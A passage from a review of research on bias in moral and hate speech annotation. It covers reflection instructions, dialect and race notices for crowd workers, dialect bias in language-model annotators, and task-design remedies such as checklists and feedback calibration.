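- The researchers told participants in advance that they would have to explain their answers in detail.
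- Participants solved a mathematical puzzle first.

The cases were about knowledge and language, not morality. In one, participants said whether Wanda knows the time when she reads it from a station clock that broke days ago but happens to be right. Most philosophers say she doesn't.

Only one of 18 comparisons with the ordinary questionnaire showed a clear difference. In the second experiment, people who expected double pay for the right answer were more likely to say that Wanda knew the time, which moved them away from the philosophers' view. In the first experiment, the promise of double pay had seemed to move people toward that view. The reversal suggests that chance produced at least one of the two results.

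The case closest to a moral label involved a film executive who adopts a profitable policy without caring how it affects the films' quality. Participants were much more willing to say that he knew the effect in advance if the films got worse than if they got better, a gap of about one standard deviation. Asking people to wait, explain themselves or solve a puzzle made no detectable difference to their answers, and neither did promising them more money.

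These experiments could have detected moderate effects, but the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed small ones. The experiments also did not test reflection in Kauppinen's sense, which involves dialogue with a philosopher. The researchers argue that his defence is less attractive than it looks, because philosophers themselves rarely reach their verdicts on cases through such dialogues. The thinner reflection they did test is the relevant kind for annotation anyway, because a guideline can ask raters to pause or write down a reason, but few projects could afford to have a philosopher discuss every item with them.

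### Instructions that did change verdicts

Asking people to think can change their moral verdicts, as it did in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. Kneer and colleagues cite a 2003 study by David Pizarro and others in which people who had to give their "most rational, objective judgment" changed their assessments of acts whose harm came about in an unusual way.

The best evidence comes from Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023). *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes their three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 people. Each person judged whether an action was acceptable in each of 48 dilemmas. In some, a moral norm such as "do not lie" forbade the action, and in others a norm such as "help those in need" required it. How much good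 and harm the action would do also varied.

The researchers analysed the answers with the CNI model, which gives a probability to each of three influences. With probability C, a person follows the consequences and accepts the action only if its benefits outweigh its costs. Otherwise, with probability N, the person follows the norm. If neither consequences nor the norm decides the answer, the person refuses to act with probability I. The invented figures below show how the model works. Each is the share of people who accept the action.

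| Dilemma | Benefits outweigh costs | Costs outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A norm requires the action | 64% | 44% |
| A norm forbids the action | 44% | 24% |

C is the difference between the columns, or 0.20. N is the difference between the rows, divided by the share of people who did not follow the consequences:

N = 0.20 / (1 − C) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

The lowest figure in the table comes from people who followed neither consequences nor norms and were willing to act anyway:

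0.24 = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) = 0.80 × 0.75 × (1 − I)

This makes I equal to 0.60. A value above 0.50 means people lean toward inaction regardless of the norm or the consequences, which is one form of omission bias.

In all three experiments, people told to think about reasons for their answers had a higher N than people told to rely on intuition, meaning they were more likely to reject actions a norm forbade and to accept actions a norm required. In the third experiment, people who thought about their intuitions did not show this increase. Time spent thinking did not explain the effect, so what people thought about seems to have mattered more than how long they took. This fits the poor results of compulsory delays in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment.

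Their preference for inaction did not change consistently. Thinking about reasons made people more willing to act in the first experiment, less willing in the second, and made no significant difference in the third. It made them more sensitive to consequences only in the second experiment. The instruction reliably changed verdicts, but there is no sign that it would reliably reduce omission bias.

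The researchers gave every group some instruction about how to think, so the gap between groups may come partly from people who followed norms less than usual because they were told to trust their intuitions. To learn how the instruction compares with none, an annotation project would need a group that received none. The researchers also did not control which reasons people considered, so a guideline that asks for reasons may affect raters differently.

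Changes of that kind can cancel out across a group. In *Does Momentary Outcome-Based Reflection Shape Bioethical Views*, Isern-Mas, Bystranowski and colleagues (2024) studied seven controversies, including abortion, vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Many people with liberal views on these issues base them on consequences, so the researchers tested whether thinking about consequences would lead other people to similar views. They identified the factual questions behind each disagreement, asked participants to reflect on them, and then compared participants' moral views with those they had given a week earlier.

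According to FiloLab, the research group of two of the paper's authors, reflection changed neither the average view nor the spread of views. Statistical models suggested, however, that participants had reasoned from outcomes. The researchers think participants were flexible in the factual answers they reached, so reasoning from those answers did not bring their moral views closer together. A project that averaged labels from a similar crowd would have got about the same results with or without the request to reflect.

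Longer teaching may do more. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that teaching people philosophy changed their views. But the new views were not necessarily less biased. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments had studied philosophy for years, and the order of the cases affected them as much as it affected other people.

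## Telling annotators the dialect of a tweet

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) told crowd workers the probable dialect of a tweet or the probable race of its author, and the workers called fewer tweets offensive. Unlike a request to reflect, this gave the workers new information about each tweet. Because the task was ordinary annotation work, the result bears more directly on annotation guidelines than most psychology experiments do.

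### How a dialect comes to look offensive

African American English (AAE) is a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people speak. Some words that sound rude in general American English are harmless in AAE. Perspective API, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic, although the two sentences mean the same thing.

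Sap and colleagues examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for toxicity. They used an automatic detector to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE). That probability had a correlation of .42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and .35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

These correlations don't prove that the workers were biased. The builders of the smaller collection searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets may have been ruder than most. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledge that checking this would take a deep understanding of how different communities swear. In the larger collection, the correlation between AAE and the label "hateful" fell from .14 to .05 when they removed tweets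 containing the forms of the n-word common in AAE.

Classifiers trained on the labels repeated the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection marked 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, the English more typical of white users. The other classifier marked 26% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of non-abusive tweets in white-aligned English. It also labelled 30.5% of the hateful, abusive or spam tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, but only 4.2% of those in AAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, reports that other researchers trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets in the same year and found racial bias in all of them.

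### What the notices did

Sap and colleagues chose 1,351 tweets from the two collections, balanced by dialect and type of toxicity. They collected five labels per tweet under each of three conditions, with different workers in each. The 110 workers in the control condition saw only the tweet. Another 143 also read that an AI system had predicted the tweet was in African American English, or whichever dialect it had detected. The remaining 81 read instead that the author was likely to be Black, or of another race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Workers who saw a notice could mark the AI system's prediction as wrong.

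Everyone answered two questions with "yes", "maybe" or "no": whether the tweet seemed offensive to them, and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. The table shows the answers for AAE tweets. The averages count "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

| Notice | Offensive to anyone: yes | Maybe | Average | Offensive to you: yes | Maybe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 25.1% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 12.5% | 0.33 |
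| Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 12.8% | 0.30 |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 15.0% | 0.25 |

Both notices lowered the average for "offensive to anyone" by a fifth. Only the race notice reliably lowered the average for "offensive to you", and it cut the share of workers who answered "yes" to that question by a third. Under the dialect notice, the average for "offensive to you" fell from 0.33 to 0.30, which was not statistically significant.

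The differences are probably real, but the reported significance levels (p far below 0.001) may be too optimistic. Each condition produced 6,755 labels from at most 143 people, and workers could label as many tweets as they liked, so a few may have supplied a large share. If the test treated each label as independent, it overstated the evidence. If workers' personal averages varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 and they all did similar amounts of work, the drop of 0.11 under the dialect notice would still be about four standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. But Sap and colleagues don't say that they assigned workers to conditions at random.

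The published results also cover only tweets in AAE, although the sample included other dialects. If the notices made workers more lenient toward every tweet, the gap between dialects may have stayed the same. The results also don't separate harmless AAE tweets from abusive ones. The averages in the table would fall if annotators learned to read "his ass" as "him", which would make their labels more accurate. They would also fall if annotators excused threats because the author was probably Black, which would not improve accuracy and would leave the people threatened, who may also be Black, with less protection.

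### Information, a rule or a warning

Neither notice told workers that they might be biased, so this result is not proof that bias warnings work on moral labels. The instructions above the tweets gave information that was partly a fact about language and partly a rule for labelling. They explained that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", and gave the suffix "-ass" and a form of the n-word as examples.

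The facts alone may have been enough to change some labels. A worker who doesn't know that "his ass" can simply mean "him" has misread the tweet, and self-examination won't reveal the mistake. Aczel and colleagues' training also seemed to help most where students lacked a piece of knowledge. On this reading, the experiment supports putting a glossary in the guidelines but gives little evidence about whether warning people against their own prejudices works.

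The race notice asked workers to judge the same words differently depending on who wrote them, whereas most bias warnings ask raters to ignore a feature, such as an applicant's looks. A developer who thinks identical posts should get identical labels would say that the notice created a bias. Sap and colleagues would reply that an in-group greeting and an outsider's insult are different acts even when they share a word. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, which is about morality, or at least policy.

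Workers may also have given milder labels without thinking any better of the tweets. Sap and colleagues mention this possibility, since people who don't want to seem prejudiced may hold back a harsh judgment when someone draws attention to race. The worry that participants gave the expected answer is stronger than usual here because the instructions showed them that answer. In the researchers' published screenshot of the race instructions, the worked examples include two tweets by Black authors, both marked as not toxic. The same page warned workers that they might get less work in future if their answers were very different from what the researchers were looking for. Workers in the control condition may have read the same warning, but their instructions didn't tell them which answers the researchers were looking for.

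The answers to the two questions offer a little evidence on this point. Whether a tweet could offend anyone depends on other people, so learning how they use words should change a worker's answer. Whether it offends the worker is closer to a report of a feeling. The dialect notice mainly changed answers to the first question, as one would expect if it taught workers something. The race notice changed answers to both. Perhaps knowing the author's likely race makes workers less offended, or less willing to admit to being offended.

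A better experiment would separate the effect of stating the dialect from the effect of explaining the words. One group would see only the dialect, another only the explanation, a third both and a fourth neither. The sample would include abusive AAE tweets, which workers should still label as abusive.

### Who could say what the right label is

If the notices corrected a bias, they should have moved the labels closer to those that speakers of the dialect would give. Sap and colleagues couldn't check this, because 75% of their workers described themselves as white and the study had no independent set of correct labels.

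Labels also depend on who the annotators are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later paper by Sap and others, found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A dialect notice may therefore correct prejudice in some workers and ignorance in others, and the averages don't show how much each contributes.

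Black raters are also not always more lenient. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did. The result covers comments in general, not AAE in particular, but it is a reason not to assume that the lower offensiveness label is right.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators each judge 100 posts containing a slur that some members of their own group have reclaimed, meaning that they use it among themselves without hostility. The annotators said whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then supposing that the author did not. For the n-word and the f-word, they tended to want fewer posts reported when they imagined an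 author from the group, but they showed no such tendency for the b-word.

This supports the general claim in Sap and colleagues' instructions, but it doesn't establish the correct label for each post. Agreement among annotators was very low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it was 0.17 for posts containing the n-word when the annotators imagined a Black author, and −0.06 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black. Only six to nine people annotated each word, all recruited through AI research networks. Still, if people from the same community disagree this much, a post may have no single correct label, and a project could instead record the share of community members who object.

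The race notice can also easily be wrong about the author's race. In a set of tweets whose authors had stated their race, the dialect detector's estimate correlated at only .21 with being African American. A notice based on that estimate will lead annotators to excuse some non-Black authors who use a slur, and it will miss many Black authors who write in general American English.

### Evidence from people since 2019

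Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. Seven years later, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* still cites the original as its evidence that telling annotators the dialect makes them less likely to label a tweet offensive. The 2022 survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* cautions that such notices are tricky and can sometimes reinforce annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

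The closest large study supports a weaker claim, that people use an author's identity when they can see it. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) compared models with 1,854 people on invented social media posts that varied in their slurs and apparent authors. People read a content policy and chose which post in each of 15 pairs was more likely to break it (Davidson, *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, 2025). An earlier paper on the project, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, reports that GPT-4o took the author's race into account when it judged racist language and reclaimed slurs, much as human annotators did.

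These people saw an author's identity in the post itself, with no instructions about how to use it, so the study suggests that the effect of the race notice did not depend entirely on the researchers' hints. But they chose the worse of two posts instead of labelling each one, so the study can't show whether people became more lenient overall.

### The same notice for language models

Developers now give much of this work to language models, which also label AAE more harshly. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models 20 short messages, each written in both AAE and standard English. On average, the models labelled the AAE version toxic 9.1 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 showed a difference in that direction. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies have since released stronger ones,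 but the agreement among models from nine organisations suggests that switching supplier alone won't remove the bias.

Telling a language model the dialect of a tweet seems to make its labels more biased. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put AAE tweets into classes such as "hate" and "abuse" more often than tweets in standard English. The rate for AAE tweets rose when the prompt mentioned the dialect, whereas telling human workers the dialect had lowered it.

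Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found an effect in the same direction on a related task. They had three models rate 2,019 AAE tweets and their standard English translations on 12 traits, such as politeness and aggression. Naming the dialect widened the gap between the ratings of the two versions. Showing a model both versions together also widened it, which is evidence against the idea that side-by-side comparison makes a model's ratings more consistent.

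The effect of naming a speaker's race varies a lot between models. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 sentences and either added a phrase saying that an African American person had said them or had a small model rewrite them in African American dialect. The table shows how often the hate speech label changed, in either direction.

| Model | Speaker named as African American | Sentence rewritten in dialect |
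|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3% | 8.5% |

The larger and newer models hardly reacted to the phrase but still reacted to the dialect. Some of the changes in the last column may be due to slang that the rewriter added while changing the grammar. But the pattern fits Törnberg's other results. When a first name was the only clue to race, all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, but when dialect was the clue, all 19 rated AAE writers less hireable, by 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained the models hard against discrimination that auditors can easily spot, perhaps even overcorrecting, but not against the less visible kind.

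Models and people may respond differently to a dialect notice partly because it gives people new information. Many workers presumably hadn't recognised the dialect or didn't know its conventions. Models have been trained on a great deal of African American English and react to it without a notice, so naming the dialect may mostly strengthen their existing associations. Models also have no reputation to protect in front of a researcher, though their training may have a similar effect when race is mentioned openly.

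Wording is another likely reason. Kondapally and colleagues told their models only which dialect a tweet was in, whereas Sap and colleagues also told people how to use that information. Davidson found that larger models given a hate speech policy came close to human judgments, and that extra prompting made models more sensitive to context. A prompt that explains what "-ass" means in AAE might therefore do better than one that only names the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also tried a prompt designed to reduce the bias, which helped in most cases, but its effect varied from run to run.

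A project can't safely test a dialect notice on human annotators and then use it on a model, or the reverse. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that even models told to play the part of particular people had biases significantly different from those of human annotators. Before adding a dialect notice to a prompt, a developer should run matched tweets through the model with and without it, and check that the gap between dialects shrinks and that abusive tweets in AAE still get flagged.

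## Reminders and competing hypotheses for crowd workers

Besides telling crowd workers the dialect of a tweet, researchers have reminded them of their own opinions or made them look at a case a second time before giving a final answer.

### Workers who agree with what they label

Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, designed a task to measure how much workers' opinions affect their labels. It covers ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, with four opinionated statements on each, two on each side. Workers mark each statement as "biased" or "neutral", following a guideline with examples, and then say how strongly they agree with a central claim on each topic, such as that abortion should be legal. The labels should depend on the wording of the statements, so any link with the workers'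 opinions is a bias.

The three researchers ran a larger study in 2019 and found that workers were more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports that the biased labels came from workers with strong opinions, including experienced workers. *Can Experience be Trusted?* reports that experience didn't protect crowd workers from anchoring either.

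This kind of bias makes the final label depend on who takes the job. Suppose a statement is worded unfairly, and 60% of the workers who agree with it call it neutral, compared with 30% of those who disagree. In an evenly split crowd, 45% call it neutral, so the majority correctly labels it "biased". If 80% of the crowd agree with the statement, 54% call it neutral, so the majority label is wrong.

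Before their 2019 study, Hube and colleagues had suggested recruiting workers with a balance of opinions, giving less weight to strongly biased workers, or making workers aware of their biases. Only the last is meant to change anyone's judgment. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) reports that the 2019 study mitigated bias in two ways, by making workers aware of their possible biases and by asking them to think about the answers other workers might give.

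This is a better result than general warnings have had in psychology experiments, perhaps because workers know what they think about abortion and can compare a statement with that opinion without searching their minds for a hidden influence. A reminder can also be useful without removing the whole bias. In the example above, lowering the 60% to 50% would leave 46% of the one-sided crowd calling the statement neutral, and the majority label would be right again.

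A different kind of remedy is to ask workers to predict what others would answer instead of giving their own verdict. This makes sense when the label should follow a shared rule, but not when a project wants each rater's own moral view. Workers' opinions may still influence their predictions, because people tend to assume that others think as they do.

Developers can also correct for the bias when they combine the labels, without trying to change how workers label. Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, built an algorithm that infers the right label while allowing for how strongly each worker favours statements that suit their views. They had 110 workers label 12 statements about gun control, half expressing liberal values and half conservative ones, as factual or opinion. The workers again showed confirmation bias. On real labels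 with some of this bias, the algorithm found the right answers more often than the standard methods they tested. The algorithm depends on there being a right answer, which is a problem for many moral labels.

*Label from Somewhere* (2026) includes interview questions for annotators who have just finished a task. One is whether they became aware of any personal assumptions and biases, and another is whether they would have liked to adjust their fairness ranking after analysing the text in more detail. The second question is likely to be more informative, because people are poor at detecting their own biases. Letting annotators change the ranking and counting how many do would be better still.

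### Seven versions of one task

Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, ran the closest test of a consider-the-opposite instruction on crowd workers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read short profiles of real criminal defendants, which listed each defendant's race, gender, age, current charge, its severity, and the number of earlier charges. The workers estimated the chance that each defendant would reoffend within two years, in steps of ten percentage points. Duan and colleagues counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of reoffending.

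They assigned workers at random to seven versions of the task. In the plain version, workers gave one estimate and moved on. Three versions asked workers for an estimate, made them think again, and then asked for a final estimate:

- In the competing-hypothesis version, workers who had put the risk above 50% had to consider whether it could be below 50%, and the other way round. They selected the features of the profile that might support this other answer, and could add reasons in writing.
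- In the opposite-race version, workers estimated the risk for a fictional defendant who was identical except for being white instead of black, or black instead of white.
- In the rethink version, workers had to spend at least 15 more seconds on the case.

The remaining versions gave workers feedback. Some workers saw how most earlier participants had judged the same defendant. Others saw the estimate of a statistical model, which the researchers had built to wrongly predict reoffending about equally often for black and white defendants. Others learned, after making each estimate, whether the defendant had reoffended.

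The first experiment had 949 participants, who each judged 32 defendants. Twenty of these were ordinary cases, balanced by race and by whether the defendant had reoffended. The second had 910 participants, who each judged 20 defendants from a set in which 57% of the black defendants and 37% of the white ones had reoffended. Duan and colleagues expected this set to reinforce racial stereotypes. In both experiments, workers could earn up to five cents more per defendant for an accurate estimate.

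### Stricter or more lenient, but no more accurate

None of the versions reliably improved accuracy. The differences between them were not statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.181) or the second (p = 0.086). Accuracy was not much above the 50% expected from guessing, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

The versions did change how strict workers were, meaning how many defendants they expected to reoffend. In the first experiment, workers who had to rethink were more lenient than those with the plain version (p = 0.049), and so were those who saw the model's estimate (p = 0.044). The competing-hypothesis group was also slightly more lenient, but not reliably so. Workers who saw earlier participants' verdicts were the strictest. Duan and colleagues think workers moved toward the feedback they got, since earlier participants had tended to predict reoffending more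 often than the new workers did, and the model had tended to predict it less often.

The pause did not have a consistent effect. In the second experiment, workers who had to rethink and those who considered a defendant of the opposite race were slightly stricter than those with the plain version. Adding a compulsory pause to an annotation project may therefore change the labels, but the organizers can't assume that the new labels are better or predict how they will change. Some workers may not have used the pause to think, because they could switch to another task while the timer ran.

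The table shows the racial gap in each version, which is the share of black defendants whom workers expected to reoffend minus the same share for white defendants, in percentage points. A negative figure means workers were harsher on white defendants. The last two columns cover the hardest cases in the first experiment, with workers divided by their scores on a test of reflective thinking.

| Version | Ordinary cases, first experiment | All cases, second experiment | Hardest cases, less reflective workers | Hardest cases, more reflective workers |
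|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.3 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 24.6 |
| Competing hypothesis | 3.6 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 24.6 |
| Opposite race | 6.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 23.7 |
| Rethink | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| Earlier participants' verdicts | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 29.9 |
| Model's estimate | 3.8 | 1.8 | −3.0 | 6.5 |
| Actual outcome | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 19.2 |

On ordinary cases (the first column), the plain version produced a gap of only 1.3 points, so the other versions had almost nothing to remove. None of the differences in the first two columns is statistically significant. The percentage of the gap removed means little when gaps are this small. For example, the competing-hypothesis task removed 98% of the gap in the second experiment but nearly tripled it in the first.

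A gap of zero may not have been the right target in the second experiment either. The black defendants in that set had reoffended more often, by 20 points, so workers who judged every case correctly would have shown a gap of about that size.

### The hardest cases

Duan and colleagues picked their hardest cases from an earlier team's data, in which ten black and ten white people judged each of 1,000 defendants. For 17 defendants, the shares of black and white people predicting reoffending differed by at least 50 percentage points, and the harsher group was always the one of the other race. Every worker in the first experiment judged eight of these cases. Most of the workers were white, and with the plain version they were much more likely to predict reoffending for the black defendants.

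This gap was mostly among the more reflective workers, and the competing-hypothesis task did not reduce it for them. In the same group, considering a defendant of the opposite race removed 4% of the gap, rethinking removed 18% and the model's estimate removed 74%. These figures are rough because each rests on about 70 workers. When Duan and colleagues analysed all the workers together, the gap was reliably smaller with the model's estimate than with the competing hypothesis, the opposite race or earlier participants' verdicts, but not reliably smaller than with the plain version.

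Considering the opposite may still work on crowd workers, even though the competing-hypothesis task failed. The workers had already committed to an estimate, which seems to matter, since Koriat and colleagues, whose procedure was more successful, asked for reasons before the answer. Selecting features also takes less thought than writing a reason, and the written reasons were optional. A longer version of the task would cost more, though, and people running projects that pay by the item would be tempted to use something like the version that failed.

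The opposite-race task may have failed because few workers were using race in the way it was meant to expose. Each worker also judged two pairs of defendants who differed only in race, and with the plain version, the gap within these pairs was only 1.1 points. Workers who give a defendant and the imagined counterpart the same estimate have no reason to revise it, and may conclude that they are unbiased.

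The large gap on the hardest cases is still unexplained. Race may affect how people read an ambiguous record even if they don't directly count race as a factor. But the black and white defendants in these cases also differed in age, charges and record, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with race, and the gap is not strictly a measure of bias.

The more reflective workers were also more accurate and more lenient than the others, but less fair, and the different versions of the task affected them more. Duan and colleagues found the lower fairness surprising and could not explain it. They suggest that the less reflective workers may have read the profiles less carefully, which would make them more likely to miss details such as race.

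These workers were predicting whether somebody would reoffend, which is a matter of fact, so the researchers could pay them for accuracy. A verdict on how blameworthy a defendant was has no answer key, so a project would have to decide which verdicts were right before it could pay for accuracy or train a model to supply fair estimates. The result is relevant to moral labels mainly as evidence about behaviour, because people who had a financial reason to be accurate and had to consider the other answer still showed a gap of about 25 points where it was largest.

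### A checklist for the person who designs the task

Instructions ask workers to resist a bias. The person who designs the task can often remove its cause instead. Draws, Rieger and colleagues, in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, adapted a checklist for business decisions into 12 questions for designers. In shortened form, they are:

| Bias | Question about the task |
|---|---|
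| Self-interest | Do workers gain money or approval by judging some items differently? |
| Affect heuristic | Could liking or disliking an item sway the label? |
| Groupthink | Can workers see how other people judged the item? |
| Salience | Could something eye-catching but irrelevant sway the label? |
| Confirmation bias | Do workers come with fixed ideas about the items? |
| Availability | Do the items call up stereotypes? |
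| Anchoring | Could one item or detail become the reference point for the rest? |
| Halo effect | Do the items contain irrelevant information? |
| Sunk cost | Do workers know at the start how long the task will take? |
| Overconfidence | Could workers overestimate their ability to do the task? |
| Disaster neglect | Do workers know what could follow if they do the task badly? |
| Loss aversion | Do workers have reason to fear that they won't get fair pay? |

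The questions about pay and length concern who takes the job and who finishes it. If workers who distrust the pay stay away, the labels will come from a skewed group, and no instruction to the remaining workers can fix that.

Draws and colleagues advise designers to go through the list before collecting labels. If their answers point to a bias, designers can measure it, change the task, or describe the problem when they publish the data. They could measure the effect of liking, for example, by asking workers how much they like each item and testing whether the responses predict the labels. Hube and colleagues measured workers' opinions in much the same way.

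Draws and colleagues reviewed research from a crowdsourcing conference between 2018 and 2020 and found that such biases could have affected the vast majority of studies, but that researchers rarely measured or reported them. The checklist makes a bias harder to overlook, but it does not measure how large the bias is. Most moral items would also be flagged for several biases at once, since people have feelings, fixed ideas and stereotypes about almost any subject that calls for a moral label. A project would still need paired cases to find out which of the suspected biases changes its labels.

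Duan and colleagues' results support including the question about groupthink. Showing workers the earlier verdicts made them stricter than most other groups, and the gap on the hardest cases was widest in that version. A project that shows annotators the majority label for reference is likely to increase any bias the majority had.

The order of information on the page can matter too. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a study that asked people for their preferences among profiles with photographs on an imitation dating website. Even people who said they had no racial bias made biased choices. Presenting the profile text before the photograph significantly reduced the bias, without requiring anyone to admit to a bias or correct for one.

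### Raters who rarely see what they are looking for

In content moderation, most items are harmless and abusive ones are rare. People who search for something rare tend to miss it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using images of white blood cells, some of which were cancerous cells called blasts.

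They first reanalysed two experiments in which 96 students had sorted such images. In the condition where only 10% of the images showed blasts, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority of seven judgments raised the miss rate, as voting does when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right.

The students knew the share of blasts in advance, so not knowing it can't explain the misses. An unsure student who knows that one image in ten shows a blast will usually be right to answer "no". This habit is harmful when a missed case is worse than a false alarm, as it is with cancer and perhaps with threats of violence.

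Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. The platform mixes unlabelled images with images that have known answers, which it uses to give raters feedback and rank them. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed blasts. The researchers set the share of blasts among the feedback images at either 20% or 50%, and asked raters for either a yes-or-no label or a probability.

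Raters who got feedback on the balanced set missed fewer blasts, and their errors were more evenly divided between misses and false alarms. Asking for probabilities also reduced misses. The largest improvement came from correcting the crowd's combined probabilities afterwards with a formula that is linear in the log odds:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the crowd gave and q is the corrected probability. The researchers estimated a and b from the images with known answers. For example, with invented values of 1.39 for a and 1 for b, a probability of 25% becomes 57% and one of 5% becomes 17%. Yes-or-no labels would have recorded both as "no", and no later correction could have distinguished them. Image classifiers trained on the corrected labels were better at finding blasts in new images.

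A moderation project could copy the feedback method by including more abusive comments among its practice items than raters will see in their real work. Both this method and the formula require comments that have a clear correct label under the guidelines. Practice items full of abuse might also teach raters to label harmless comments as abusive, so the project should count false alarms as well as misses. The experiment gives some reason to prefer the feedback method to a warning such as "don't overlook rare cases", which leaves raters to guess how much to change.

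### Smaller questions, paired responses and suggested answers

A project can also change the question. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers first asked ten annotators whether TikTok comments were anti-immigrant. The annotators had written guidelines, but their agreement was only 0.175, where chance alone would give 0. The researchers read the labels and found that annotators seemed to disagree about where criticism of immigration policy becomes hostility to immigrants.

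The researchers therefore split the question in two for the main study, asking annotators whether a comment referred to immigrants and then whether it portrayed them negatively. This is a sensible way to make raters apply each criterion. But they also recruited new annotators and kept only six of eight after a qualification round, so any improvement in agreement might be due to the new annotators instead of the new questions.

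*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) combines a specific warning with a rule and a paired case. To test whether language models favour responses for superficial reasons, the researchers rewrote responses to add a superficial feature and had two annotators check the results. The annotators saw the original and rewritten responses with a definition of the bias, and judged whether the response that had been better was still better once they set the feature aside. The guidelines included the rule that the feature "is never a reason to prefer a response". These instructions follow most of the recommendations from experiments on warnings, but the researchers used them only to check their data and did not compare them with a plainer instruction.

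Many projects now show annotators a language model's suggested label, which can anchor their judgments. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), researchers checked for this in hate speech labelling by having annotators label 500 new items without the hints. Agreement between annotators was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them, and 0.94 in both cases after the researchers filtered the labels. They conclude that the hints barely reinforced the model's views.

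Agreement between annotators can't show whether the hints biased their labels, because annotators could agree as much as before even if the hints had moved them all toward "hateful." The same people had also worked with the hints before labeling the new items, so they may have carried over the model's standards. A better check would give the same items to two groups of new annotators, show the hints to one group, and count how often that group's labels move toward the model's.

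## Do moral labels change, or only confidence?

To learn how many labels an instruction changes, a project needs to know how many would have changed without it. People often give a different verdict on the same moral case a week later, even without a bias warning or a request to reconsider. But they rarely abandon a verdict they gave a few minutes ago, even after reading several reasons against it.

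### Reading reasons after giving a verdict

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) gave people moral dilemmas with two options. After choosing one, participants read reasons for that option, for the other option or for both, and then chose again. People who read only opposing reasons switched more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the differences were consistently small. Most people kept their first choice whichever reasons they read, and that choice predicted the final one much better than their opinion of the reasons did. They also rated reasons for their choice more favourably than reasons against it, regardless of how they said they had made that choice.

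Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, used a very similar procedure with 3,001 American crowd workers. Each person took a side on one political question, such as whether to allow animal testing, drone strikes or fracking, and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. They then read eight reasons for their position, eight against it, or all sixteen, and rated how compelling each was. Finally, they chose a side and rated their confidence again.

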